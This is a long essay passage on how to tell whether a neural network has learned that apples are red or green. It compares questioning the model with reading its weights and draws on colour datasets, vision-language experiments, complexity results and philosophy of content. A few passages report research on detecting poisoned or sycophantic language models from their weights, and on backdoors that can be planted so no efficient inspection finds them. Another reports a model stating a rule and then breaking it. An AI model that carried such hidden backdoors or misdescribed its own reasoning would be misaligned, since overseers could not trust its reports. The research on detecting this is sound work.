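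These probabilities are uncertain evidence for the probabilistic reading of "red or green" because the prompt contains "most". If 35 per cent of apples are green, "Most apples are green" is false, so a network that followed the literal meaning would put nearly all its colour probability on "red". An opening such as "The apple she picked was" avoids that problem, but the probabilities may then reflect which colours writers bother to mention.

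The tester then asks the network to judge four statements: apples can be green, apples can be blue, apples can't be green, and apples can't be blue. A network that always answers "true" gets two right, and so does one that links apple to green and ignores "not". Only a network that handles both the colours and the negation should get all four right consistently. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* found that edited models often fail on negated questions like these.

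A network might pass all these tests and still be unable to use the fact except to answer questions about colour. So the tester gives it a choice that depends on the fact: "A cook needs Granny Smiths. One crate holds red apples and the other holds green ones. Which crate should she open?" The question doesn't mention the colour of Granny Smiths, but the answer depends on it. The tester could also ask for the colour of a hidden apple that is not red, to rule out a network that has learned only about red apples.

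Finally, the tester rewords every question, changes the order of the options and translates some questions into other languages. This rules out answers that depend on one familiar sentence. If each question offers four colours and the guesses are independent, five lucky guesses in a row should happen about once in 1,000 attempts. But a network that guesses "green" once will probably guess it again after a small change of wording, so five close paraphrases may provide little more evidence than one question.

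The three readings of "red or green" predict different answers to some of these questions. The last column uses the 60, 35 and 5 per cent from above.

| Question | Every apple is red or green | Some varieties are red, others green | Colours have probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an apple be yellow? | No | Yes, as an exception | Yes, 5 per cent are |
| An apple is not red. What colour is it? | Green | Probably green | Green, with a probability of 88 per cent |
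| What colour is a Granny Smith? | Red or green | Green | Green, if the probabilities depend on variety |
| How many of 100 apples are red? | Can't tell | Can't tell | About 60 |

A network that accepts yellow apples does not hold the strict version. It could still hold both of the other versions, since someone can know both which varieties are green and how common they are. Even a perfect set of answers would not show whether the network stores the fact separately or derives it from other facts.

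### Colours in text and colours people see

To judge whether a network's colour probabilities are right, a tester needs to know how common each colour really is. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, collected these colour frequencies for 521 common objects, including apples. The title refers to their comparison between an octopus, which has no colour receptors, and a language model that has to learn about colour from text alone.

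Paik and colleagues showed crowd workers the name of each object and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how often it appears in each of the 11 basic English colours: red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink, black, white, grey and brown. They then turned each set of ratings into proportions, so a worker who rated apples 5 for red, 4 for green and 1 for yellow would contribute 50, 40 and 10 per cent. To catch careless workers, they included spinach in every batch and rejected the batch if the worker rated spinach half green or less. They also removed a few odd answers, such as one from a worker who rated stop signs equally red, yellow and green, probably thinking of traffic lights.

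The resulting Color Dataset, or CoDa, records people's impressions, and the scale probably exaggerates rare colours. In the dataset, for example, lemons are only 73 per cent yellow. The order of the colours is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

Text gives a different picture because people tend not to state the obvious, a habit known as reporting bias. In Google's collection of phrases from books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Someone judging only by those counts would conclude that about four in five bananas are green. Reporting bias should affect apples less, because they vary in colour and writers therefore have a reason to mention it. Across the dataset, Paik and colleagues found that a colour word came before the object's name in 5.6 per cent of mentions for objects with one usual colour, 9.7 per cent for objects with several, such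 as apples, and 20.3 per cent for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts.

The researchers tested 14 text-only models, all versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa or ALBERT, with openings such as "Most apples are". For GPT-2, they completed the sentence with each of the 11 colours and compared the probabilities of the finished sentences. The other models filled in a blank. The score measured how well two rankings of the colours agreed, where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For objects with several usual colours, the models' rankings scored 42 against people's ratings and 63 against the counts from books. The results for the other two groups were almost the same.

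So the models' answers matched what people write more closely than what people see. They were also little better than simple counting. For objects with several usual colours, RoBERTa ranked the most common colour first 33 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for counts from books. The method favoured the models, because Paik and colleagues tried several phrasings for each object and kept the best result.

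Paik and colleagues concluded that text alone inherently limits what a model can learn about colour. They based this on a small classifier trained to predict colour proportions from a model's activations. On objects the classifier had not seen, it scored 64 with CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions, and 55 with the text-only RoBERTa. But 55 is well above the mid-40s that RoBERTa scored through its answers. The classifier had learned from 311 rated objects how people use the scale, which may account for some of the gain. Still, the result fits the later finding that networks can have factual knowledge that their answers don't show. All these models are small and old by current standards, so their scores don't show how well a current text-only model would do, and there seems to be no published rerun on such models.

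### When current models see a colourless apple

Most recent studies of object colour use vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. This lets a tester show a model a picture that contradicts what it has learned. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) used pictures of objects in the wrong colours and found that models often gave the colour in the picture instead of the usual one. A model that calls a blue strawberry blue may therefore still have learned that strawberries are red.

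In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) made about 20,000 images by colouring in known percentages of black-and-white outline drawings, 220 of objects and 25 of abstract shapes. They asked five models and 173 people questions such as "What color is the apple in the image?"

When a drawing had no colour, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B gave the object's usual colour 15 to 25 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did. No model made this mistake with abstract shapes, so the colours must have come from what the models had learned about the objects. When 20 per cent of a drawing was in the object's usual colour, all five models named that colour for most objects, while people answered "white" about 70 per cent of the time.

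These mistakes are useful for finding stored knowledge. If a model calls an uncoloured apple red, the colour can't have come from the picture, and the model wasn't asked what colour apples usually are. The answer is evidence of a link between apples and red that is strong enough to interfere with another task. It may be weaker evidence about a link to green, because a model that links apples to both colours might answer only with the more strongly linked one.

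### Whether a peeled apple is still red

An apple's colour also depends on what has happened to it. Peeling a red apple leaves it white. A network with a fixed link from "apple" to "red" would get this wrong unless the word "peeled" changed the result. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can work out how combining two concepts changes their properties in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*.

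The dataset covers three types of property. A component property comes from one of the concepts in a phrase, as when an apple on a toothpick is red. An emergent property appears only in the combination, as when the apple on the toothpick is unstable. A cancelled property belongs to one of the concepts but is lost in the combination, as crispness is in a rotten apple. Each of the 12,315 entries contains a phrase, a property and its type: 8,201 are component, 2,501 emergent and 1,613 cancelled. The researchers took phrases from comparisons in ordinary text, used language models to suggest properties, and had people label the results. They left out phrases listed in ConceptNet because a model might remember what those mean.

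In two of the tasks, the model writes its own answer. It either names an emergent or cancelled property of a phrase, or invents a phrase that has a given emergent property. For cancellation, the score is

$$C = \max\{\max(R_{\text{apple}}, R_{\text{peeled}}) - R_{\text{peeled apple}},\ 0\},$$

where each $R$ is a rating from 0 to 1 of how strongly something has the property. Suppose the property is red, and the ratings are 0.9 for "apple", 0.1 for "peeled" and 0.05 for "peeled apple". The score is 0.85, so "red" would be a good answer. The emergence score subtracts in the other direction. GPT-4o provided the ratings, which had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings on 300 pairs. The table shows the average scores, multiplied by 100.

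| | Name an emergent property | Name a cancelled property | Invent a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| People | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |

The people did best on emergent properties, but o1 (an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024) named cancelled ones better than they did. The human scores come from only five students, and Song and colleagues used the best result when several students answered the same sheet. Newer models might well score higher on all three tasks.

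The remaining task was to identify a property's type. GPT-4o was right 56.4 per cent of the time, and people 81 per cent. Much of the gap comes from sorting properties into categories. For example, GPT-4o called 59.6 per cent of component properties emergent, which is a mistake about where a property comes from, not whether the thing has it. When Song and colleagues counted only whether GPT-4o recognised that the thing had the property, its accuracy was 82.6 per cent. But for 29.2 per cent of the cancelled properties, it chose a label implying that the thing still had them, which is like calling a peeled apple red.

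A test of what a network has learned about apple colour should include questions about peeled, rotten, unripe and toffee-covered apples. If the network answers "white" for a peeled apple but "red" for the skin of a sliced one, it treats red as the colour of the skin, a detail that a link between the words "apple" and "red" doesn't contain.

### Checking what an inspector has found

Suppose an inspector has found a promising link between "apple", "red" and "green" in the weights. To test whether the network uses it, the inspector can weaken the link and ask again which crate holds the Granny Smiths. If the answer changes while answers about limes stay the same, the network was probably using the link. If nothing changes, the network may contain a second copy of the link, as Stich's objection to Clark's test suggests.

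Asking the network questions also shows how the link combines with other information. A head's table of word pairs has the same row for "apple" whether or not the apple is peeled, so the change from red to white must come from other parts of the network. Asking about a peeled apple shows the combined effect of those parts and is much faster than trying to find them all.

Inspectors can also question the network to test a label they have given to something inside it. Suppose they strengthen a direction they have labelled "red". If the model starts to call bananas red, the label looks right. If it writes "danger" and "stop" more often but still calls bananas yellow, the direction may represent warnings, which often appear near the word "red". Reading the passages that activated the direction might not have revealed this difference.

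Inspecting a network and questioning it sometimes give different results, and it isn't obvious which to trust. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) gave three vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 grey pictures of 708 kinds of object. They asked the models what colour the object was in the picture (the right answer was grey) and what colour it typically is in the real world. They also trained linear probes to predict the typical colour from the models' activations, and tested the probes on kinds of object they hadn't been trained on. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

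| | Molmo | mPLUG-Owl | PaliGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the colour in the picture | 23.4 | 14.9 | 17.3 |
| Asked for the typical colour | 44.5 | 25.6 | 4.1 |
| Probe for the typical colour | 42.7 | 40.6 | 43.2 |

For Molmo, asking worked as well as the probe. PaliGemma scored only 4.1 per cent when asked about typical colours, while the probe scored 43.2 per cent. Answering "white" to everything would have scored 14 per cent, so PaliGemma's low score probably reflects how it handles this kind of question more than what it has learned about objects. But the probe's success doesn't show that PaliGemma uses the information, and the probe may have picked up textures or shapes that tend to go with certain colours. The dataset also gives each object a single colour, so neither method could have found that an object is typically "red or green".

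### When the wording changes the answer

PaliGemma's result shows why a tester should not rely on a single prompt. A model's choice of colour words can also depend on what it is describing. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5 used common colour names for 55 per cent of plain patches but 90 per cent of objects. A strict scoring rule could count such a difference in wording as an error, for example by marking "crimson" wrong for a red apple.

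Trying many wordings helps, but the tester must then decide how to combine the results. Suppose a network answers "red or green" to 12 of 20 versions of a question and only "red" to the other eight. The best result, which Paik and colleagues would have kept, shows what the network can produce under favourable conditions, and the average shows how reliably it does so. The best result seems more relevant to whether a network has learned a fact at all, since one badly understood question can hide a lot of knowledge.

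However, the best of many attempts also gives luck more chances. A network that guesses independently among four colours will pick a particular one at least once in 20 attempts with a probability of

$$1 - 0.75^{20} \approx 0.997.$$

A fair comparison would require asking the network about the invented dravin in the same 20 ways. If the best answer about dravins looks as good as the best answer about apples, the test shows only that guesses sometimes succeed.

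### Answers worked out on the spot

A network can also work out an answer when asked, without having stored it. For "apples are red or green", this may not matter, because a belief derived from facts about Granny Smiths and Red Delicious can still be tacit. The problem is worse when asking the question creates the opinion it was meant to reveal.

Nemitz and colleagues asked models what percentage of an object must be a certain colour before the object can be called that colour. When the models were shown a drawing, they gave higher percentages the more of it was coloured. For objects with a usual colour, Qwen3.5-9B's answer rose from 30 per cent with an uncoloured drawing to over 60 per cent with a fully coloured one, while GPT-5's hardly changed. Nemitz and colleagues conclude that the models construct such rules in response to the picture rather than retrieve them from a stable internal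 representation.

The models also often broke the rules they had just given. GPT-5-mini did so in nearly 60 per cent of cases involving objects with a usual colour. In one example, it set the threshold at 50 per cent, noted that an apple was mostly white, and called it red. Its estimates of the coloured area were close to the true values, so misjudging the amount of colour probably wasn't the cause. A model's description of how it uses colour words can therefore be inaccurate.

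People's rules were not fixed either. Those who stated a threshold before seeing the drawings gave 60 per cent on average, and those who stated it afterwards gave 52 per cent. They actually switched to the colour name at about 33 and 26 per cent respectively. Nemitz and colleagues attribute the gap to people's tendency to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured, but the errors they cite, of 10 to 20 per cent, seem too small to explain all of it. Only the models followed their rules less often for familiar objects than for abstract shapes, which is a more reliable difference between them and people.

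A tester can look for answers made up on the spot by asking the same question, such as what colour apples are, in unrelated contexts like a recipe, a painting lesson and a conversation about cars. If the answer changes with the context, the network probably has no stored answer. A consistent answer is weaker evidence of a stored fact, because the network may make the same inference every time.

### Facts nobody thought to ask about

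The most serious objection to questioning a network is that it reveals only what someone thought to ask about. Suppose a network has learned from strange training data that green apples cure colds. It could answer every question about colour correctly, and a tester who asked only those questions would never discover the error, even if a question about colds would have revealed it.

More questions help, but the number needed grows quickly. Asking about each of the 11 colours for all 521 objects in the Color Dataset takes 5,731 questions. Repeating them under 100 conditions, such as peeled or rotten, takes 573,100, and using every pair of those conditions takes about 28 million, all still about colour. Nobody can test every possible input, so testers must rely on a sample, which may leave out the few questions that a strange belief affects.

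Much of this objection also applies to inspection, since probes and fixed word lists are limited to concepts that somebody chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders, however, can reveal a pattern before anyone has asked about it.

One reply is to ask open-ended questions. "Tell me everything you know about apples" doesn't mention colour or medicine, so the topics come from the network. Song and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by giving models a phrase and asking for a property. But the answers will tend to contain what people usually write about apples. Reporting bias may also exclude facts that seem too obvious to mention, and a rare belief may not appear in the first hundred answers.

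A tester can also have another language model write the questions and choose new ones based on the answers. Such a system could ask about 1,000 objects overnight, detect that answers about green apples mention health more often than answers about red ones, and ask more about that difference. It can cover far more than a fixed list of questions, but it can only follow up on answers it flags as odd. If it was trained on the same strange text as the network being tested, it might not flag the claim about colds.

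The automated scoring may also be biased. In Song and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was both tested and used to score the answers. Its ratings put it 3 points behind the students at naming cancelled properties, while two people's ratings of a 30-item sample put it 9 points behind. The sample is too small to prove that GPT-4o favoured its own answers, but the difference is a good reason to have people check some of the scores.

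Inspection can also suggest questions that neither a person nor a language model would have thought of. If a sparse autoencoder shows that a medicine feature activates on "green apple" but not on "red apple", a tester can ask the network what green apples are good for. The answer may suggest that the feature responds to apple-flavoured cough sweets, or that the network has wrongly learned that green apples cure colds.

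## Whether inspection could ever replace running the network

A simple argument suggests that inspection could replace every query. Its first premise is that a network's weights and architecture (the plan for which numbers to multiply, and in what order) fix its output for every input. This is true of a language model's probabilities, and although the words it writes may also depend on a random draw, the draw carries no information about the network's concepts. The second premise is that a behavioural query reveals only outputs. So the weights fix anything that queries could reveal, and someone who could read them well enough would never need to query the network.

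Both premises are true, but they prove only that the information is in the weights, not that anyone can extract it with less work than simulating the network. The digits of 8,051 determine its prime factors, 83 and 97, but finding them takes a calculation. Similarly, an inspector could work out what a network writes after "Most apples are" by multiplying the input through every layer with pencil and paper, but this, like any simulation, would be a behavioural query on a copy of the network.

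Inspection can replace running the network for some networks. If a network computes $y = 3x$, its one weight is enough to work out the output for every input, so running it adds no information. Inspection has an advantage over simulation when one calculation determines the outputs for many inputs.

### What current readers of weights can do

At least one working network has passed this test. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied a network that plays the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written the network's weights directly, without training. The researchers asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the weights into an ordinary program. The two models had the rules of the game and could analyse the weights with code, but they could not run the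 network, any of its layers or the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The translations also showed that the network ignores the bricks in every position.

This network was unusually easy to read because Astra had designed it as a set of rules and only about 4 per cent of its weights were nonzero. Ordinary training leaves nearly all weights nonzero. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could tell from the weights where things were on the board, but it mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did. A simple heatmap of the first layer shows people the same layout.

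Language models are even harder to inspect. Astra identified a small language model that someone had poisoned during training in all 10 runs, and one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10, but it never found the trigger or described the bad behaviour. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises an earlier MIT study in which Astra tried to spot a model trained to be sycophantic. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. It succeeded on all three pairs of models when it could also see their attention patterns, which have to be recorded while the model runs.

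The size of the network also matters. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra, working without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. The smallest GPT-2 has about 36,000 times as many weights as the larger of these networks.

### How hard exact answers can be

Better tools for reading networks may overcome some of these limits, but others are mathematical. For example, determining whether any input could make a network output 1 can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. The puzzle lists conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that every condition is met.

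One unit can check one condition. With $f$ setting negative numbers to zero, $f(c-a-b)$ is 1 if $c$ is true while $a$ and $b$ are false, which is the only way to break the condition above. Otherwise it is 0. Give the network one such unit $h_i$ for each condition, and let its output be

$$f\Big(1-\sum_i h_i\Big).$$

The network outputs 1 if its input solves the puzzle and 0 if it doesn't. A method that could always tell whether such a network ever outputs 1 could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind. These puzzles are NP-complete. No known method solves all of them without the work growing extremely fast, in the worst cases, as the puzzles get larger, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A puzzle with 100 letters has about $10^{30}$ possible inputs, although running the network on any one takes only a moment.

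The result applies to exact answers about all possible inputs, for the hardest networks anyone could build. It doesn't show that a network trained on text is one of the hard cases. It also gives no reason to prefer queries to inspection, since a tester who can only run the network must look for the same input with less information.

Finding the smallest circuit can also be hard, even on a short list of prompts. Suppose a network's output is the sum of its hidden neurons. Neuron A is active on prompts 1 and 2, B on prompts 3 and 4, and C on prompts 1 and 3. The smallest set that keeps the output above zero on all four prompts is A and B. With thousands of neurons and prompts, this becomes the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the logic puzzles. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), cited in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), analyze the complexity of circuit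 discovery. In practice, an inspector can settle for a small circuit without proving it is the smallest, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse models.

Other theorems concern which questions an inspector can express. *Query Languages for Neural Networks* (Grohe et al., 2025) compares two formal languages for asking about a network. The black-box language can refer only to inputs and outputs, as in "Is there an input for which 'blue' scores higher than 'red'?" The white-box language treats the network as a graph with weighted connections, and can add up and compare the weights. In general, each language can express questions that the other can't. For example, no black-box question can establish how many neurons a network has, because networks of different sizes can compute the same function.

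Their main theorem covers feedforward networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and piecewise linear units, such as those that use $f$. For these networks, the white-box language can express every black-box question that uses only linear conditions. This makes precise the claim that a reader of weights needs no queries, but it does not address how long the answer takes to compute. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of inputs, whereas the logic puzzles become hard as that number grows. It does not cover transformers, because attention is not piecewise linear.

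Worst-case hardness matters less if trained networks have structure that an inspection can exploit. Software routinely solves large practical logic puzzles because they have such structure, and trained networks may have it too. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, that neural networks are "already clean". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles", the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range, have one main job. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but that some of the reaction to it is overblown. Even if the estimate is right, knowing each neuron's job would not by itself show what billions of weights do together. Under widely accepted cryptographic assumptions, a person can also plant some behaviours in a network that provably no efficient inspection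 of its finished weights can detect.

### Proofs and estimates from weights

Inspection has one clear advantage over queries, because a proof from the weights can cover every input. Suppose that after any prompt about apples, a network gives "red" a score of 1.5 and "blue" a score of $f(a)+f(-a)$, where $a$ depends on the prompt and lies between −1 and 1. An inspector wants to prove that the network never prefers "blue". Each of the two terms can reach 1, so a quick bound on their sum is 2, which is too high to rule out "blue". But $a$ and $-a$ can't both be positive, so at most one term is above zero. The sum therefore never exceeds 1, which is less than the score for "red". A tester who tried a million prompts would only know that none of them had produced "blue".

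Finding the better bound required noticing how the two units are related. Without such insights, an inspector may have to check each combination of on and off units separately. Fifty units can have up to $2^{50}$ combinations, about $10^{15}$, so a short proof usually depends on understanding the mechanism.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has a more modest aim than proof. It wants to estimate a network's average output from the weights, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses the name "matching sampling principle" for the conjecture that this is always possible. The estimator may use an explanation of the network's structure, which can be about as long as the network itself.

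In a hypothetical example from the same post, a network writes "apples are blue" only when three independent conditions hold, each of which is true of one input in a million, so the probability of that output is $10^{-18}$. Anyone who knows this structure can estimate the probability from about three million samples by measuring each condition separately. Estimating it from the network's answers alone would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

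ARC wants its estimates to be deductive, meaning that they don't rely on unseen inputs resembling the ones already checked. Suppose a network takes $n$ yes-or-no inputs, a rough analysis of its weights predicts an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A deductive estimate would be $100/2^n$, because without a reason for those 100 results to apply elsewhere, the prediction of 0 stands for the other inputs. Even if the network always outputs 1, a deductive estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why.

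In May 2026, ARC researchers published an estimator that uses no samples at all. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied feedforward networks whose weights are random numbers, as they are before training. Take one unit that computes $f(3x_1+4x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent draws from the standard bell curve. The sum inside $f$ also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Setting its negative half to zero gives an average of

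$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 1.99.$$

No input has passed through the unit. An average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.03.

The next layer is harder because its inputs are correlated and no longer follow bell curves. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants describe spread and correlation, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates how each layer changes these numbers, from one layer to the next up to the output. For networks of width $n$, tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error that shrinks roughly as $1/n^K$.

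Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, each with about $n^2$ multiplications, to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method reduces the total from order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to order $n/\varepsilon^2$. At a width of 256, that would mean 256 times fewer multiplications, apart from constant factors. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions in place of $f$, independent random weights and bell-curve inputs. It also requires $\varepsilon$ to be no larger than about $1/n$, and the guarantee holds on average over random networks as they become very wide.

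Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the method with sampling on networks of width 256 with the usual $f$, allowing each the same number of arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's, and with four, 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight layers, sampling was more accurate when the method tracked fourth-order cumulants. According to the paper, the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it for the hardware.

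The advantage was greatest for rare events. Using as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. A tester who ran that many samples would have about a 99 per cent chance of never seeing such an event.

However, a network with random weights has learned nothing about apples. Training creates relationships among neurons that low-order cumulants can miss, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that an estimator for a trained network would need advice about which relationships to track. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes collecting this advice by watching training and recording each structure as it forms, but ARC acknowledges there that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide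 hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. There are no comparable results for a trained transformer.

Text is another obstacle, because nobody has a formula for the prompts that people write. ARC is willing to use samples to learn about the inputs, as long as the analysis of the network itself is deductive. Such an estimator might one day calculate how often a language model would call apples blue, without running the model. But somebody would still have to choose that question, and the answer would be a number. ARC expects that the explanation behind the number may be as incomprehensible to people as the network, so even a fully successful estimator might not give an inspector the sentence "apples are red or green".

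### What the numbers are about

There is also a philosophical reason to doubt that weights are enough. On many theories, a state is about apples partly because of the information it carries, which depends on what causes it, and partly because of how the system uses it. Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept have the same form. A network's weights describe how a state depends on numerical inputs and how numerical outputs depend on the state, but they don't record what those numbers stand for outside the network.

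*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* includes an experiment that shows this gap. Claude Opus 5.5 received all the weights of a small network as plain text. The network sorts pictures into the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a public image collection. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude found this division in the weights and named the collection with 90 per cent confidence. The experimenter then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing the network's accuracy. Claude still grouped the four vehicle outputs together and named CIFAR-10, but every pair of categories it interpreted was wrong. It had apparently taken the names from its memory of the standard order. For example, it called output 2 "bird" when it was now "airplane".

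Most of these experiments were single runs, and a better reader might not have made Claude's mistakes. The weights determine which patterns of pixels favour each output, so such a reader might have worked out that output 2 responds to wings against a blue sky. But the reader would still need to know that the inputs are the red, green and blue values of a photograph, which is information about how people use the network.

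Externalists about meaning hold that even a complete description of a system's insides can leave open what its states are about. Hilary Putnam's best-known example concerned water, but the same argument can be made with apples. People on a distant planet with no apples might use the word "apple" for a different fruit that looks and tastes the same, and everything they write about it might match what people write about apples on Earth. Two networks trained in the same way on the two sets of text would then have identical weights. According to an externalist, one would have beliefs about apples and the other about the distant planet's fruit.

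Inspection could not tell the two networks apart, and neither could querying them, because the networks would answer every question in the same words. Externalism is therefore a problem for both methods, and the way to solve it is to find out where the training text came from.

Chalmers discusses two classic accounts of how to interpret a person from scratch, which differ in a similar way. Donald Davidson's interpreter has only the person's behaviour to go on. David Lewis's interpreter has all the facts about the person as a physical system and must "solve for the rest", namely the person's beliefs, desires and the meanings of their words. Someone inspecting a network's weights resembles Lewis's interpreter. But if content depends on history and surroundings, as externalists hold, the weights and behaviour are not enough to determine it.

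Chalmers replies by appealing to narrow content, the part of a state's content that depends only on what is inside the system. Both networks in the example represent something like "the round fruit that people call 'apple', which grows on trees, goes into pies and is red or green". This shared content is enough to explain what each network writes. An inspector who wants to know whether a network links apples to green doesn't need to know which planet's fruit the network's concept refers to.

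Narrow content is useful to an inspector only if the relationships inside a network are distinctive enough to identify it. Some evidence suggests they can be. In the MIT study, Astra received only the middle layers of three small language models, without the embedding and unembedding matrices. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights*, it correctly named what each model had been trained on (Python code, English or Japanese in Latin letters) in all six attempts. Structure can therefore reveal something about content even without the tables that connect it to characters, although telling English from Python is much easier than telling a fact about apples from a similar fact about pears.

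Even the logical operation that a smaller part of a network performs can be ambiguous. For example, a unit with two inputs might output 1 if either input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| First input (red) | Second input (green) | Output | If 1 means yes | If 0 means yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no, no: no | yes, yes: yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no, yes: yes | yes, no: no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes, no: yes | no, yes: no |
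| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes, yes: yes | no, no: no |

The same unit with the same weights computes "red or green" if 1 means yes and "red and green" if 0 means yes. To tell which, an inspector has to find out whether something red raises or lowers the first input, either by tracing the connections back to words or by running the network.

Larger circuits can also have more than one explanation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery, because different analyses can produce distinct circuits for the same behaviour. One analysis might attribute a network's answer about apples to a single attention head that links "apple" to "red". Another might attribute it to several feed-forward units that together make the same link. Either the head or the units might be enough to produce the answer when the other is frozen.

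This doesn't make the explanations equally good in every respect. Someone who only asks the network questions is no better off, because answers alone are compatible with even more mechanisms. Further interventions can often distinguish between explanations. For example, if the head alone produces the answer in normal use and the feed-forward units are a backup, freezing the units should change nothing, while freezing the head should make the units more active. But when two explanations of part of a network predict the same result for every possible change to the network, studying that part alone can't decide between them. This is true of the two readings of the "or" unit until someone connects its inputs to colours.
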